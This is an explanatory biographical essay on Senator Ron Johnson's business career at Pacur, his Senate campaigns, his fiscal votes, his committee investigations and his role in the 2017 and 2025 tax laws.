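# The business and political career of Senator Ron Johnson

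## Running Pacur and winning the 2010 Senate election

Ron Johnson is an American businessman and Republican politician who has represented Wisconsin in the United States Senate since January 2011. Before that, he ran Pacur, a plastics manufacturer in Oshkosh, and had never held public office. He won his seat in 2010 by defeating the Democratic incumbent, Russ Feingold, beat Feingold again in 2016, and won a third term in 2022. In the Senate, he became known as a fiscal hawk who prioritized lower government spending and smaller deficits. He chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees federal agencies, from 2015 to 2021, and became chairman of the Senate Budget Committee on July 21, 2026.

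A few Senate procedures recur throughout his career. Committee chairs come from the majority party and largely decide which bills and hearings their committees take up. Under the filibuster, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to proceed, so a party with a narrow majority usually cannot pass laws alone. The main way around the filibuster is budget reconciliation, which lets tax and spending bills pass by simple majority. Before Congress can write a reconciliation bill, both chambers must adopt a budget resolution that sets deficit targets for particular committees. The Senate Budget Committee drafts the Senate's resolution, so its chairman helps shape the process from the start. Under the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill for lacking a real budgetary effect, and keeping it then takes 60 votes.

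### Pacur and its owners

Johnson was born in Mankato, Minnesota, in 1955. In 1977 he earned a degree in business and accounting from the University of Minnesota and married Jane Curler. He worked as an accountant while studying for a master's degree in business, then left the program in 1979 and moved to Oshkosh, where Jane's brother, Pat Curler, was starting a plastics company called Pacur, a contraction of his name.

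Pacur makes plastic sheet by extrusion, which means melting plastic and forcing it through a flat die. Other firms then mould the sheet into finished packs. Pacur's main product, according to the trade magazine MPO (2021), is sheet made of PETG, a clear, tough polyester, for rigid medical device packaging. In *Mr. Johnson, plastics processor, goes to Washington* (Goldsberry, 2011), Johnson said that Pacur also worked in polypropylene and made lenticular sheet, the ridged plastic that gives printed pictures an illusion of depth or movement. It exported about a fifth of its output, with China among its largest foreign markets. He added that he had found it easy to compete with large companies because of the bureaucracy they worked under, an argument he would soon make about government.

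He started as a machine operator and accountant, and became chief executive in the mid-1980s when Curler left. In 1987 the family sold Pacur to Bowater Industries for $18 million. Johnson stayed on to run it as Bowater's employee, and bought it back in 1997. He therefore owned Pacur for about thirteen of the three decades in business that he later campaigned on.

Whether Johnson founded Pacur became an issue in his 2010 and 2016 Senate campaigns. In April 2016, a campaign news release referred to "the Oshkosh plastics manufacturing company he started in 1979". *The incomplete claim that Sen. Ron Johnson ‘started’ Pacur* (Kertscher, 2016), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated the claim half true. Pacur grew out of Wisconsin Industrial Shipping Supplies, a firm owned by Pat Curler. That firm began making pallets in New London in 1977, according to a company profile on the SHRM jobs site, and took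 the name Pacur in 1979, when it built the Oshkosh plant. Johnson called himself a co-founder early in the 2010 race, then acknowledged that he had joined several months after Pacur's start. He also said that he "just kind of came along for the ride as the accountant". In August 2010, less than three weeks before the Republican primary, the company changed the founding date on its website from 1977 to 1979 and added a note about the predecessor. Johnson's spokesman told Kertscher that Johnson had "helped build Pacur into a great Wisconsin success story" and had never contradicted the history of its beginnings. *Senator Johnson Holds Millions in Cash to Avoids Conflicts, Profits* (Fitzgerald, 2011), a Bloomberg article that Johnson's Senate office reposted, still described him as Pacur's founder.

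His critics objected more to Pacur's customers than to the date. His father-in-law, Howard Curler, headed Bemis, a large packaging company, and a post on the left-wing site Daily Kos (2010) described the early Pacur as a captive supplier to a Bemis plant across the street. A critic in HuffPost (2011) claimed that the "vast majority" of Pacur's business still went to Bemis subsidiaries, one of them run by another of Johnson's brothers-in-law. Pacur does not publish its sales, so outsiders cannot check that share. His wife's family clearly played a part at the start, since his first boss was her brother. But an outside buyer paid $18 million for the business and kept Johnson in charge for a decade, and he then ran it as owner for even longer. It is fair to say he "helped build" Pacur, but "self-made" leaves out the family ties that got him into the business.

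Public help for Pacur also became an issue in the campaign, because Johnson argued that government does not create jobs. Pacur won approval for a $1.5 million loan financed by industrial revenue bonds in 1983, and for another $2.5 million about two years later. Private investors buy such bonds and accept a lower return because the interest is tax-free, so the company can borrow more cheaply. Novak (2010), in *Toss-ups*, an article for FactCheck.org, put the saving at roughly 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, or $60,000 to $100,000 a year on $4 million before any repayment of principal. Feingold ran an advertisement that gave the impression that Pacur had received $4 million of taxpayers' money, which Novak judged misleading. The advertisement also mentioned a 1979 federal rail grant that predated Johnson's arrival at the company. But Novak considered the loans subsidised, while the Johnson campaign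 said they were neither special treatment nor a subsidy and that Pacur had repaid them as promised.

### The race against Feingold

Johnson entered politics through the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that formed in 2009 against federal spending and President Barack Obama's programme. That October Michelle Litjens, a local Republican organiser, invited him to address a Tea Party rally in Oshkosh on government regulation of business. According to Milwaukee Magazine's *The Rise of Ron Johnson* (2013), he agreed to speak if he could talk about health care instead. His first child had been born with a serious heart defect, and surgeons had rebuilt the upper chamber of her heart when she was eight months old. He told National Review (2010) that she had a chance at a full life because he and his wife were free to seek out the most advanced surgery available, and that Obama's health bill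 put this kind of medicine at risk.

Listeners urged him to run for the Senate. In the Washington Examiner's *From Tea Party insurgent to last man standing*, he recalled his standard answer, that he would not "because I'm not crazy". He has consistently said that he changed his mind because of the passage of the bill that became the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. Speaking to the Ripon Society, a Republican group, in 2011, he traced the decision specifically to the Senate's first vote for the bill, in December 2009. Litjens remembers him as less reluctant than his account suggests. She told CNN's Murray and Simon, in *Sen. Ron Johnson’s evolution from Tea Party insurgent to conspiracy theory promoter*, that he came to her months after the speech and insisted on running even though she tried to talk him out of it.

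In early April 2010 she took him to a meeting of conservative operatives in Madison. Christian Schneider, a former campaign manager who wrote an inside account of the race for a conservative Wisconsin think tank, says that people there rolled their eyes and checked their watches. Tommy Thompson, a popular former governor, led Feingold in polls and kept other Republicans waiting until he ruled himself out in mid-April. Johnson declared in May, about a week before the state party convention. His main rival there was Dick Leinenkugel, who had served as commerce secretary under a Democratic governor, a serious handicap with Republican delegates. Leinenkugel withdrew during the convention and, to general surprise, endorsed Johnson, who left with the party's backing. Another candidate, the developer Terrence Wall, also dropped out. The late start left no time to court donors, which favoured a candidate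 who could fund his own campaign. When the columnist George Will asked how much of his wealth he would spend if necessary, Johnson replied "All of it", as Will reported in Townhall (2010). Johnson took 85 percent of the primary vote in September.

His programme rested on two objections to Obama's first two years. He wanted Congress to repeal the health law, which he called "the greatest assault on our freedom in my lifetime" (Sidoti, 2010). His campaign usually described it as a "government takeover". The law in fact extended coverage largely through private insurers and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel rated one of his advertisements on the subject false. Schneider, who sympathised with Johnson, thought that rating absurd. After the election, Johnson put the claim more carefully, telling Goldsberry he believed the law was "designed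 to lead to" a takeover.

Johnson's other target was the 2009 stimulus, a package of spending and tax cuts meant to pull the economy out of recession. He said the country would have been far better off spending none of it and letting the economy recover on its own. In a PBS report, he called federal borrowing "intergenerational theft" and complained that federal spending had risen from about 20 percent of the economy to 25 or 26 percent. Part of such a rise comes from the recession itself, which shrinks the economy and increases spending on benefits. Feingold retorted that Johnson had never said a word about George W. Bush's deficits.

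When pressed on what he would cut, Johnson said he was not going to "start naming things to be attacked about". A few months after the election, he told Goldsberry that he favoured a constitutional amendment capping federal spending at 20 percent of the economy. Such a cap limits total spending but leaves the cuts to be chosen later, so voters in 2010 knew the size of the government he wanted but very little about which programmes would shrink.

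Johnson's reticence was partly a response to a bad summer. He had blamed sunspots for some global warming, said he was "not anti-Big Oil" during the BP oil spill while he held BP shares, and had to back away from remarks about drilling in the Great Lakes and licensing guns. Schneider describes a staff that taught him it was better to say too little than too much, and a campaign manager who wanted no contact with the press at all. The campaign relied on television. In its best-known advertisement, Johnson used a whiteboard to count the Senate's members by profession, listing 57 lawyers, one accountant and no manufacturers. He prepared for three debates with Feingold in what he called "murder sessions". He told an aide after the last debate that it had been hard, but he came through all three without serious damage.

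Feingold led narrowly in May and June. By mid-September Johnson led by seven points in a Rasmussen poll, and he never fell behind again. On November 2 he won with 1,125,932 votes to Feingold's 1,020,841, or 51.9 percent to 47.0, and became the first Republican to win a Senate election in Wisconsin since 1986.

Johnson's own contribution to his win is hard to separate from the strong year Republicans had nationally. They gained more than 60 House seats in the same election. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Why Sen. Russ Feingold is trailing in Wisconsin polls*, political scientist Charles Franklin pointed to the 2004 race, when Feingold easily beat Tim Michels, another businessman with a nearly identical platform. Franklin concluded that the national mood against Democrats mattered most. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Feingold also heavily outspent Michels and could not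 do the same to Johnson.

### The campaign loans and the $10 million

Johnson's campaign spent $15.3 million and Feingold's $15.5 million, according to Federal Election Commission records. Johnson's fortune thus let him match the spending of a well-funded incumbent, and outside groups spent almost entirely on his side. In September, Ramde (2010) had warned in *Easy race over for Johnson; now faces Feingold in Wis* that Johnson would have to guard against the perception that he was trying to buy the seat.

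Some accounts list his own share as $9 million and others as $8.7 million. The Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats, took both figures from the election filings. Johnson lent the campaign $8,938,465 and got $230,000 back, which left $8,708,465. Because the money was a loan, the campaign could still repay him. Johnson said he would not ask donors for it, but *Ron Johnson Uses Donor Funds to Pay Himself Back* (Goddard, 2023) relays a 2023 Journal Sentinel report that he was paying himself back hundreds of thousands of dollars on his old campaign loans.

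The longer dispute concerns a different payment, $10 million in deferred compensation (pay for past work) that Johnson received from Pacur in the months after the election. He listed it in a financial disclosure report filed in May 2011. The payment looked to his critics like a refund of his campaign spending, and federal law forbids corporations to contribute to congressional candidates or reimburse their campaign costs. The Democratic Party of Wisconsin eventually asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate.

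Johnson denied any connection and said the money was back pay for running Pacur without a salary since 1997. Litke (2016), in *Did Ron Johnson approve a $10 million payout for himself?*, calculated that this came to about $770,000 a year, which a plastics trade publication considered fairly typical for the owner and chief executive of a firm of Pacur's estimated size. Johnson still had income while he was unsalaried. A Journal Sentinel report, quoted by the liberal blog Crooks and Liars, put his earnings from capital gains, corporate profits and real estate at between $1.3 million and $2.3 million a year from 2005 to 2008.

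The size of the payment is therefore easier to defend than how he arrived at it. Companies usually set deferred pay aside each year under a written agreement. Johnson described the $10 million as an "agreed-upon amount" fixed at the end of his tenure. When the Journal Sentinel asked who had agreed to it, he answered, "That would be me." People For the American Way, a liberal advocacy group, quoted the passage. He also told the paper's reporter that he did not have to explain it further "to someone like you", a reply that Washington Monthly (2011) and others repeated.

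The payment's legality depended largely on when the deal was made. The election lawyer Brett Kappel explained in Talking Points Memo's *Ron Johnson Ducks TPM Questions On His $10 Million Payday* that a deal made before Johnson became a candidate would make it a legitimate payment to him personally, but without such a deal, the company might be funding his campaign. Asked which it was, Johnson said that he had complied with the letter and spirit of the law, and walked off to vote. Other election lawyers told the Journal Sentinel in 2011 that he had probably broken no law, and that proving otherwise would require a written agreement or other direct proof of a plan to reimburse him.

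Litke found in September 2016 that no such proof had surfaced and that the Federal Election Commission had never issued a public finding. Johnson's spokesman said tax auditors had reviewed the payment and "took no issue with it". Litke rated Feingold's description of the payment as a "sweetheart corporate payout" half true. Four days later, the Democratic group American Bridge's *Ron Johnson's Shady Campaign Finance History Under Scrutiny, Again* (2016) cited a new Journal Sentinel report that Johnson and Pacur had settled the package after the election. If so, Johnson could not use the simplest defence, the one Kappel described. But the timing would still not be evidence that he lent the money in 2010 expecting the company to reimburse him, which the allegation depends on.

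Johnson sold his stocks, bonds and mutual funds before taking office, "to avoid even a hint of a conflict of interest", as he told Fitzgerald. He also sold most of Pacur and handed its management to his younger brother Barry, but kept a 5 percent share. He decided against a blind trust, in which an outside manager controls the assets, reasoning that his family would still own the company. He held the share until 2020, when the private equity firm Gryphon Investors bought Pacur. *Ron Johnson’s wealth boosted by stake in company* (2022), a release from the Democratic campaign group Senate Majority PAC, reproduces a Guardian investigation which reported that he declared $57 million in income connected with his Pacur stake over his first ten years in the Senate.

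## Spending fights, investigations and two re-elections, 2011 to 2022

Johnson entered the Senate in January 2011 with seats on the Budget Committee and the Appropriations Committee, which writes the yearly bills that fund federal agencies. He soon became known for voting against deals his own party's leaders had negotiated, usually because he thought they cut too little spending.

### Votes against spending

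In April 2011 Republican leaders and President Obama averted a government shutdown by agreeing to cut just under $40 billion from that year's spending. *Johnson says he'll vote no on current-year budget deal* (Gilbert, 2011) reported that Johnson wanted deeper cuts. He had backed a House Republican pledge to cut $100 billion, according to a message from him quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Republican Sen. Ron Johnson to Vote Against Spending Deal*. In an interview with ABC's Jonathan Karl, published on Good Morning America's website, he called the sums in dispute "pennies" beside a national debt of $14 trillion. That August he also opposed a deal to raise the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, in return for $2.4 trillion of cuts over a decade. He told Contorno, in *Seven months into Senate term, Ron Johnson stays the course*, that he voted no "to send a message that we're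 not seriously addressing the problem". Both deals passed comfortably without him, so he could register his opposition without risking a shutdown or a default.

Johnson's statements and votes in 2011 suggest that he supported that year's budget from Paul Ryan, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Budget Committee, although some biographical accounts say he opposed it as too mild. Ryan proposed $6.2 trillion of cuts over ten years. On the day Ryan released the plan, Johnson's office praised House Republicans for their courage in *Johnson Statement on House Republican Budget Plan* (2011). Johnson said the plan was what the country needed but that Congress should also bind itself with firm spending limits, according to WisPolitics' *Johnson likes Ryan's plan, but wants hard spending caps* (2011). In May he became an original cosponsor of a separate balanced-budget proposal by Senator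 Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, as his office announced in *Johnson Statement on Federal Budget* (2011). Later that month he voted to take up Ryan's budget, as the Democrats' Senate campaign committee (DSCC) noted in *Johnson Makes Clear That Republicans Are Being Vague About Medicare*. The motion failed 40 to 57, with five Republicans against, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 77*. Johnson voted the same way on Ryan's next budget in 2012.

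In 2011 Johnson protested against the Senate's handling of the budget by holding up a resolution authorising military action in Libya. That December he lost a leadership election to Roy Blunt of Missouri by 25 votes to 22. In 2013 he gave up his seat on the Appropriations Committee, complaining that its other members were too permissive about spending. Many senators prize a seat there because it lets them steer money to their states.

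In June 2014, after reports that veterans' hospitals had concealed long waiting times, the Senate passed a bill to expand veterans' care by 93 votes to 3. Johnson was one of the three who voted against it. He objected that the Senate had rushed the bill through without considering savings elsewhere to pay for the new spending.

In March 2020 Johnson voted for the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law of about $2 trillion, although he disliked its Paycheck Protection Program, which offered businesses forgivable loans. A year later he opposed President Joe Biden's $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan. Senators normally agree to skip the reading of a bill's text, but Johnson refused, arguing that nobody had had time to study it. Clerks read all 628 pages aloud to a mostly empty chamber for almost eleven hours. They finished after two in the morning, and no Republican was there to object when Democrats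 cut debate from twenty hours to three. The Senate passed the bill the next day.

### The 2017 tax law

Johnson had most influence over a law that reduced revenue, the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which was President Donald Trump's main tax law. Republicans were using reconciliation to pass it and could lose no more than two of their 52 votes in the Senate. In November 2017, Johnson became the first Republican senator to announce that he would vote no. "If they can pass it without me, let them," he said, according to ProPublica's *Secret IRS Files Reveal How Much the Ultrawealthy Gained* (2021).

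Johnson objected to the gap between the bill's tax treatment of corporations and of pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed on their owners' personal returns. The bill cut the top corporate tax rate from 35 percent to 21, but most American businesses are pass-throughs and do not pay corporate tax. The Senate bill let their owners deduct 17.4 percent of business profits before calculating their tax, and Johnson wanted more. On December 1 he announced his support in exchange for a 23 percent deduction, a figure he gave in his office's *Johnson Ensures Lower Rate For Pass-Through Businesses* (2017). House and Senate negotiators settled on 20 percent in the final law.

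Guenther (2024), in *The Section 199A Deduction*, a guide for members of Congress, gives the example of a single man whose restaurant earns him $140,000 of his $180,000 total income. He can deduct 20 percent of the restaurant's profit, or $28,000, which saves him $6,720 at the 24 percent rate that applied to that slice of his income in 2024. An owner in the top bracket saves more per dollar, because the full deduction lowers the rate on business income from 37 percent to 29.6 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. On $1 million of profit, that owner saves $74,000, about $9,600 of which comes from the increase in the deduction from 17.4 to 20 percent.

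Above certain incomes, doctors, lawyers, accountants and others who sell personal services lose the deduction, and other owners face a cap based on their firm's wages and property. Property developers, who often have valuable buildings and few employees, complained about an earlier version that counted only wages. Johnson forwarded a letter from one of them, Milwaukee donor Ted Kellner, to senior Republicans and called the treatment of such firms "grossly unfair". The final law let owners count property too. ProPublica obtained the exchange by suing the Treasury Department.

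ProPublica also had confidential tax records, which showed large gains for two of Johnson's biggest backers. Dick and Liz Uihlein, who own the packaging distributor Uline, and Diane Hendricks, who owns a roofing wholesaler, had together given about $20 million to groups supporting him in 2016. In 2018 they deducted $215 million under the provision. The bill already contained a 17.4 percent deduction before Johnson held out, so if nothing else had changed, his increase accounts for roughly $28 million of that total, worth about $10 million in tax. Johnson wrote to ProPublica that he wanted to keep pass-throughs competitive with corporations and that his position "had nothing to do with any donor". He did not say whether he had discussed the change with the Uihleins or Hendricks.

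Critics also said that Johnson had helped himself, because he still held a small share of Pacur, which was a pass-through. In 2022 the group Opportunity Wisconsin ran an advertisement accusing him of pushing through a "special tax loophole" for his family's business before selling his stake for $5 million. PolitiFact rated the claim half true because Pacur did benefit, but so did millions of other firms, and Johnson had made his demand in public. The Democratic Party of Wisconsin's *Ron Johnson pushed tax cut that benefited his family* cited a newspaper's review of property records, which found that his family was buying luxury properties that could also qualify for the tax cut. "Now, did my business benefit? Sure," Johnson told donors in April 2022, adding that tax relief for everybody benefits everybody.

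The highest earners gained the most from the deduction, however. Heim (2022), in *Yes, a tax break Ron Johnson pushed for in 2017 has benefited America's wealthiest more*, cited a study by Treasury economists showing that in 2018 the top 1 percent of Americans by income saved close to $25 billion through it, the rest of the top tenth a little over $12 billion, and everyone else about $6 billion. Johnson told a Milwaukee television station that he had acted "for the many, not the few", since most businesses are pass-throughs. Most businesses are indeed pass-throughs, but most pass-through profits go to the owners of a few large ones.

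The law as a whole also added to the debt he had campaigned against. The Congressional Budget Office, in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2018), expected it to raise economic output by an average of 0.7 percent through 2028. Even after counting the revenue from that growth, Edelberg (2018), in *How the 2017 Tax Act Affected CBO's Economic and Budget Projections*, estimated that the law would add $1.85 trillion to deficits, including interest. Johnson has long wanted to reduce the deficit by cutting spending, and he objects to raising taxes to do it. His record is therefore more consistent on limiting government than on limiting debt. He had refused to expand veterans' care without offsets, yet he voted for a far larger tax cut that lacked them. Congress originally set the pass-through deduction to expire at the end of 2025, partly to limit the cost. It later made the deduction permanent,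 according to the University of Illinois Tax School's *One Big Beautiful Bill Implements Significant Tax Package*.

### Chairing the Homeland Security Committee

Johnson chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2015, when Republicans took the Senate majority, to February 2021. The committee handles legislation on the Department of Homeland Security, the civil service and the general running of government, and it can investigate almost any federal agency. With the committee's authority, its chairman can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents.

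Much of the committee's work drew little attention. Johnson sponsored a law that modernised the system for sending emergency alerts to phones, televisions and radios. The committee also handled several early bills on agencies' use of artificial intelligence and the 2018 law that created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect federal networks. It investigated the veterans' hospital in Tomah, Wisconsin, where doctors had overprescribed painkillers and a former Marine had died in 2014 from a mixture of drugs.

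Johnson also used a committee hearing to promote the "right to try" bill, which he sponsored and Trump signed into law in 2018. The law lets people with life-threatening illnesses ask a manufacturer for a drug that has passed only the first phase of human trials, without permission from the Food and Drug Administration, though the manufacturer can refuse. The idea fits the argument about medical freedom that he had made since his first campaign. Opponents pointed out that the agency already approved about 99 percent of such requests, so the law removed a safeguard and did little to improve access.

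His investigations of political figures made him far better known. He had already clashed with Hillary Clinton in January 2013, when she testified as secretary of state about the attack on the American mission in Benghazi, Libya. As chairman, he investigated her use of a private email server for government business and the FBI's decision not to recommend charges. His staff published successive drafts of the FBI director's statement on the case, which showed that officials had changed "grossly negligent", a phrase with legal consequences, to "extremely careless".

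That inquiry overlapped with another, on the FBI's investigation of links between Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. Two FBI officials who had worked on both cases, Peter Strzok and Lisa Page, had exchanged messages hostile to Trump. In January 2018 Johnson cited a reference in them to a "secret society" and said that an informant had described secret meetings. The full message, when released, read like a joke, and Johnson conceded that it might have been one. The Justice Department's inspector general later found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the Trump investigation, but he identified 17 significant errors and omissions in its applications to wiretap a former Trump adviser. These findings gave Congress good reason to examine the FBI's conduct, but much less support for the plot that Johnson described.

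The Biden inquiry was the most disputed of Johnson's investigations. Hunter Biden had held a paid seat on the board of Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company, while his father, then vice president, led American policy on Ukraine. Johnson himself helped lead the Senate's Ukraine caucus and tried to persuade Trump to release military aid that Trump had frozen in 2019. He said he "winced" when an American ambassador told him the freeze was tied to Ukrainian investigations that Trump wanted, but he accepted Trump's denial and voted to acquit him in the impeachment trial that followed.

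Johnson and Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chaired the Finance Committee, published their staffs' report in September 2020, six weeks before the presidential election between Trump and Joe Biden. The staff found that Hunter Biden's seat on Burisma's board, an apparent conflict of interest, had been awkward for American diplomats pressing Ukraine about corruption, and that two officials had raised concerns at the time. They also listed millions of dollars in payments from foreign nationals to Hunter Biden and his associates. They did not substantiate Trump's allegation that Joe Biden had changed American policy to help his son or Burisma, and wrote that the board seat's effect on policy was "not clear".

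Democrats accused Johnson of spreading Russian disinformation. One of his contacts, the former Ukrainian diplomat Andrii Telizhenko, had promoted claims that Ukraine interfered in the 2016 election, and the Treasury Department sanctioned him in January 2021 as part of a Russian-linked influence network. The FBI warned Johnson in August 2020 that Russia might be using him. He replied that the agents gave him no specifics, and he came to believe they had arranged the briefing so that it could be leaked. Some Republicans were also uneasy, including Mitt Romney of Utah, a member of the committee, who said Congress should not spend taxpayers' money on damaging political opponents. Johnson insisted he was doing legitimate oversight, but he had weakened that defence in August 2020 by telling an interviewer that exposing corruption in the agencies would help Trump win re-election.

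### Claims about COVID-19 and the 2020 election

In the last months of his chairmanship, Johnson held hearings on treating COVID-19 early with existing drugs. He accused the media of hiding the benefits of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and ivermectin, an antiparasitic. Large clinical trials found that neither worked against the disease. One of his witnesses wrongly testified that masks and social distancing do not slow the virus. YouTube suspended Johnson for a week in 2021 over a video about such treatments.

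Johnson said that he supported the COVID-19 vaccines but that officials overstated their importance. In 2021 he suggested that the vaccines had killed thousands of people, relying on a federal database of deaths and illnesses after vaccination. Anyone can submit a report to that database, and a report does not establish that the vaccine caused the death or illness. By then, 245 million doses had been given, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found evidence that the vaccines might have caused three deaths. Johnson's communications adviser later retreated from the claim.

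Johnson said Democrats had "gamed the system" in Wisconsin in the 2020 election, and in December he held a hearing on alleged irregularities. Biden had won the state by about 20,700 votes. A partial recount that Trump paid for slightly increased that lead, and courts rejected the challenges. Johnson planned to object when Congress counted the electoral votes on January 6, 2021, but withdrew after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. He later disputed that the attack was an "armed insurrection", although police had reported armed people in the crowd over their radios.

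In 2022, House investigators revealed that one of Johnson's aides had tried on January 6, 2021, to arrange for the senator to hand Vice President Mike Pence false slates of electors from Michigan and Wisconsin. Pence's aide refused. Johnson said his own involvement had lasted only seconds, when he put one of Trump's lawyers in touch with his staff. He had acknowledged in private that Biden had won, and he eventually did so in public.

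Johnson defends such claims as a way to raise uncomfortable questions, let people consider other ideas and hold the media to account. He has said that people use the label "conspiracy theorist" to silence those who "want to expose the truth". This defence is strongest for questions that were still open when he asked them, such as how well an untested treatment worked in the spring of 2020. It is weaker for claims he kept making after trials or recounts had settled the matter, and weakest for doubts he raised about a result he privately accepted.

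### The 2016 and 2022 elections

Johnson won both re-elections after many people had expected him to lose. In December 2014 the Washington Post rated him the most vulnerable senator up for re-election in 2016, and Feingold, who was running against him again, led in almost every independent poll. Johnson declined to finance his own campaign again, saying he had already made his "$9 million investment in this country". National Republicans withdrew their support because they thought the race was lost, and he turned for help to Ryan, by then Speaker of the House. Feingold's campaign outspent Johnson's by about $24 million to $20 million, but the Uihleins and Hendricks gave several times that difference to outside groups supporting Johnson.

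Johnson again ran as a businessman against a career politician, but dropped his call to repeal the health law. His advertisements showed him helping a couple adopt a child from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and changing his grandson's nappy. The polls had narrowed to about a point by the end of the race. On November 8 he won by 1,479,471 votes to 1,380,335, or 50.2 percent to 46.8. He did especially well among rural white men without college degrees, who also carried Trump to a surprise win in Wisconsin. Trump's popularity doesn't fully explain Johnson's win, since Johnson received about 74,000 more votes in the state than Trump did, helped by a stronger showing in the Milwaukee suburbs.

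In that campaign he had pledged to serve only two terms. He broke the pledge in January 2022, saying that people had urged him to run and that "America is in peril". He was the only Republican senator seeking re-election that year in a state Biden had carried, and his approval rating had been falling since 2019. His Democratic opponent, Lieutenant Governor Mandela Barnes, led most polls that summer and called Johnson a Washington insider, much as Johnson had described Feingold.

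Johnson and his allies focused their autumn campaign on crime. They presented Barnes as too extreme, pointing to his support for ending cash bail, the money defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial. Barnes accused Johnson of exploiting fear while doing nothing for communities affected by crime. Johnson moved ahead in the polls and won by 1,337,185 votes to 1,310,467. The certified margin of 26,718 votes, or one percentage point, was the smallest of his three victories.

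Johnson won even though the Republican candidate for governor lost on the same ballot. The Democratic incumbent, Tony Evers, beat Tim Michels, the businessman whom Feingold had defeated in 2004, by about 90,000 votes. Johnson received almost 69,000 more votes than Michels, and Barnes received about 48,000 fewer than Evers. Johnson therefore needed people who also voted for Evers or skipped the governor's race. The attacks on Barnes probably helped him win them, although the vote totals do not show how much was due to the attacks and how much to the advantages of a two-term incumbent.

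## The 2025 tax and spending law and the Budget Committee chair, 2025 to 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers, and his party put most of his programme into one reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It extended the 2017 tax cuts, many of which were due to expire at the end of the year, and cut Medicaid and food assistance. The House version also included the AI moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. Johnson wanted less spending. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and could lose only three votes, which gave him the kind of leverage he had used in 2017 to seek a larger tax cut.

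### The "rounding error"

The House bill included about $1.5 trillion in spending cuts over ten years. Johnson told CNN that this was only $150 billion a year, "basically a rounding error" compared with annual spending of over $7 trillion, according to AlterNet's *GOP senator threatens House megabill*. He asked for about $6 trillion in cuts, which he said would return spending to its pre-pandemic level.

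Johnson's figures come from his essay *The Ugly Truth About the "Big Beautiful Bill"* (Johnson, 2025). The federal government spent $4.45 trillion in fiscal 2019. In January 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected spending of $7.03 trillion for fiscal 2025, an increase of 58 percent. The Treasury's final total was about $7.01 trillion. The budget office also projected spending of $89.3 trillion over fiscal years 2026 to 2035. A cut of $1.5 trillion is 1.7 percent of that sum, and $6 trillion is 6.7 percent.

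The 58 percent figure overstates how much the government grew, because prices, the population and the economy grew too. Spending rose from 20.6 percent of gross domestic product to 23.3 percent. Returning to the 2019 share would have meant cutting about $800 billion in 2025 alone, so Johnson's proposed cuts of $600 billion a year were a fairly modest version of his own goal. His benchmark was pre-pandemic spending adjusted for inflation and population, according to The Daily Signal's *Sen. Ron Johnson Proposes Alternative to 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Returning to 2019 spending without those adjustments would have halved projected spending over the decade. The government would still have spent an average of $8.3 trillion a year after his $6 trillion of cuts.

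Johnson put much of the blame on pandemic spending that Congress had never reversed. But Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt account for more than half of the increase in spending since 2019, and ending emergency programmes does little to shrink them. If Congress spared all three, cuts on the scale he wanted would fall heavily on Medicaid, defence and the rest of the budget. Such cuts would also be hard to pass, since the House had approved its bill by a single vote. The Washington Examiner commentary *Ron Johnson’s demand for a return to pre-pandemic spending levels* (2025) called his demand a nonstarter.

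His argument about deficits was stronger. In June he published a 31-page analysis, which his office summarised in *Sen. Johnson Releases Budget Reconciliation Report*. The budget office had projected in January that deficits would total $21.1 trillion over ten years, and it estimated that the bill, at that stage, would raise the total to $24.1 trillion. The White House expected $18.6 trillion, but only by assuming $2.8 trillion of tariff revenue and another $1.5 trillion of spending cuts. Even that came to $1.86 trillion a year, barely below the $1.9 trillion average under Biden, which Johnson had called unacceptable. He admitted that he was not an economist and that his assumptions might be flawed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ron Johnson ramps up ‘big, beautiful bill’ opposition* (2025). He also questioned whether the 2017 tax law had paid for itself and wrote that tax cuts "do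 not automatically pay for themselves", a notable concession because he had voted for that law without offsets.

### From no to yes

Johnson wrote in his newsletter *The Ugly Truth About the Big Beautiful Bill* (May 2025) that, at a minimum, the bill should not increase the annual deficit. He compared the bill to the Titanic. On May 25 he predicted that enough Republican senators would hold it up "until the president gets serious about spending reduction and reducing the deficit", as reported in Axios' *Sen. Johnson predicts he has enough Senate allies* (2025).

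On Saturday, June 28, the Senate voted on whether to open debate on the bill. Johnson first voted no, then cast the deciding vote in favour, according to WMRA (2025), a public radio station. He changed his vote after meeting with Republican leaders about further steps to reduce the debt. Pecorin, Peller and Murray (2025) reported in *Key Senate holdout says he'll vote for Trump's megabill* that two days later he still said he was a yes only on opening debate and hoped to add a provision on new Medicaid enrollees.

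Johnson told NPR that Trump and his staff had committed to "a reasonable pre-pandemic level of spending" and to a way to reach and maintain it (WCBU, *Sen. Ron Johnson on why he decided to support President Trump's spending*, 2025). He said he could not accept Biden-era deficits as normal but added, "I realize we can't do it all in one bill, not even close" (Michigan Public, *Republican Sen. Ron Johnson 'satisfied' with Trump's bill after initial opposition*, 2025). Trump's commitment was a political promise, and the bill did not require the president or Congress to reach any particular level of spending. Johnson therefore gave up his leverage before he could know whether Trump would deliver.

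On July 1 the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, so any Republican who voted yes could have defeated it by voting no. Johnson explained his vote in a newsletter, *We Have Only Just Begun* (2025), arguing that the law had prevented an automatic tax increase of $4 trillion and that Democrats had let the 2017 tax cuts stand when they controlled Congress and the White House.

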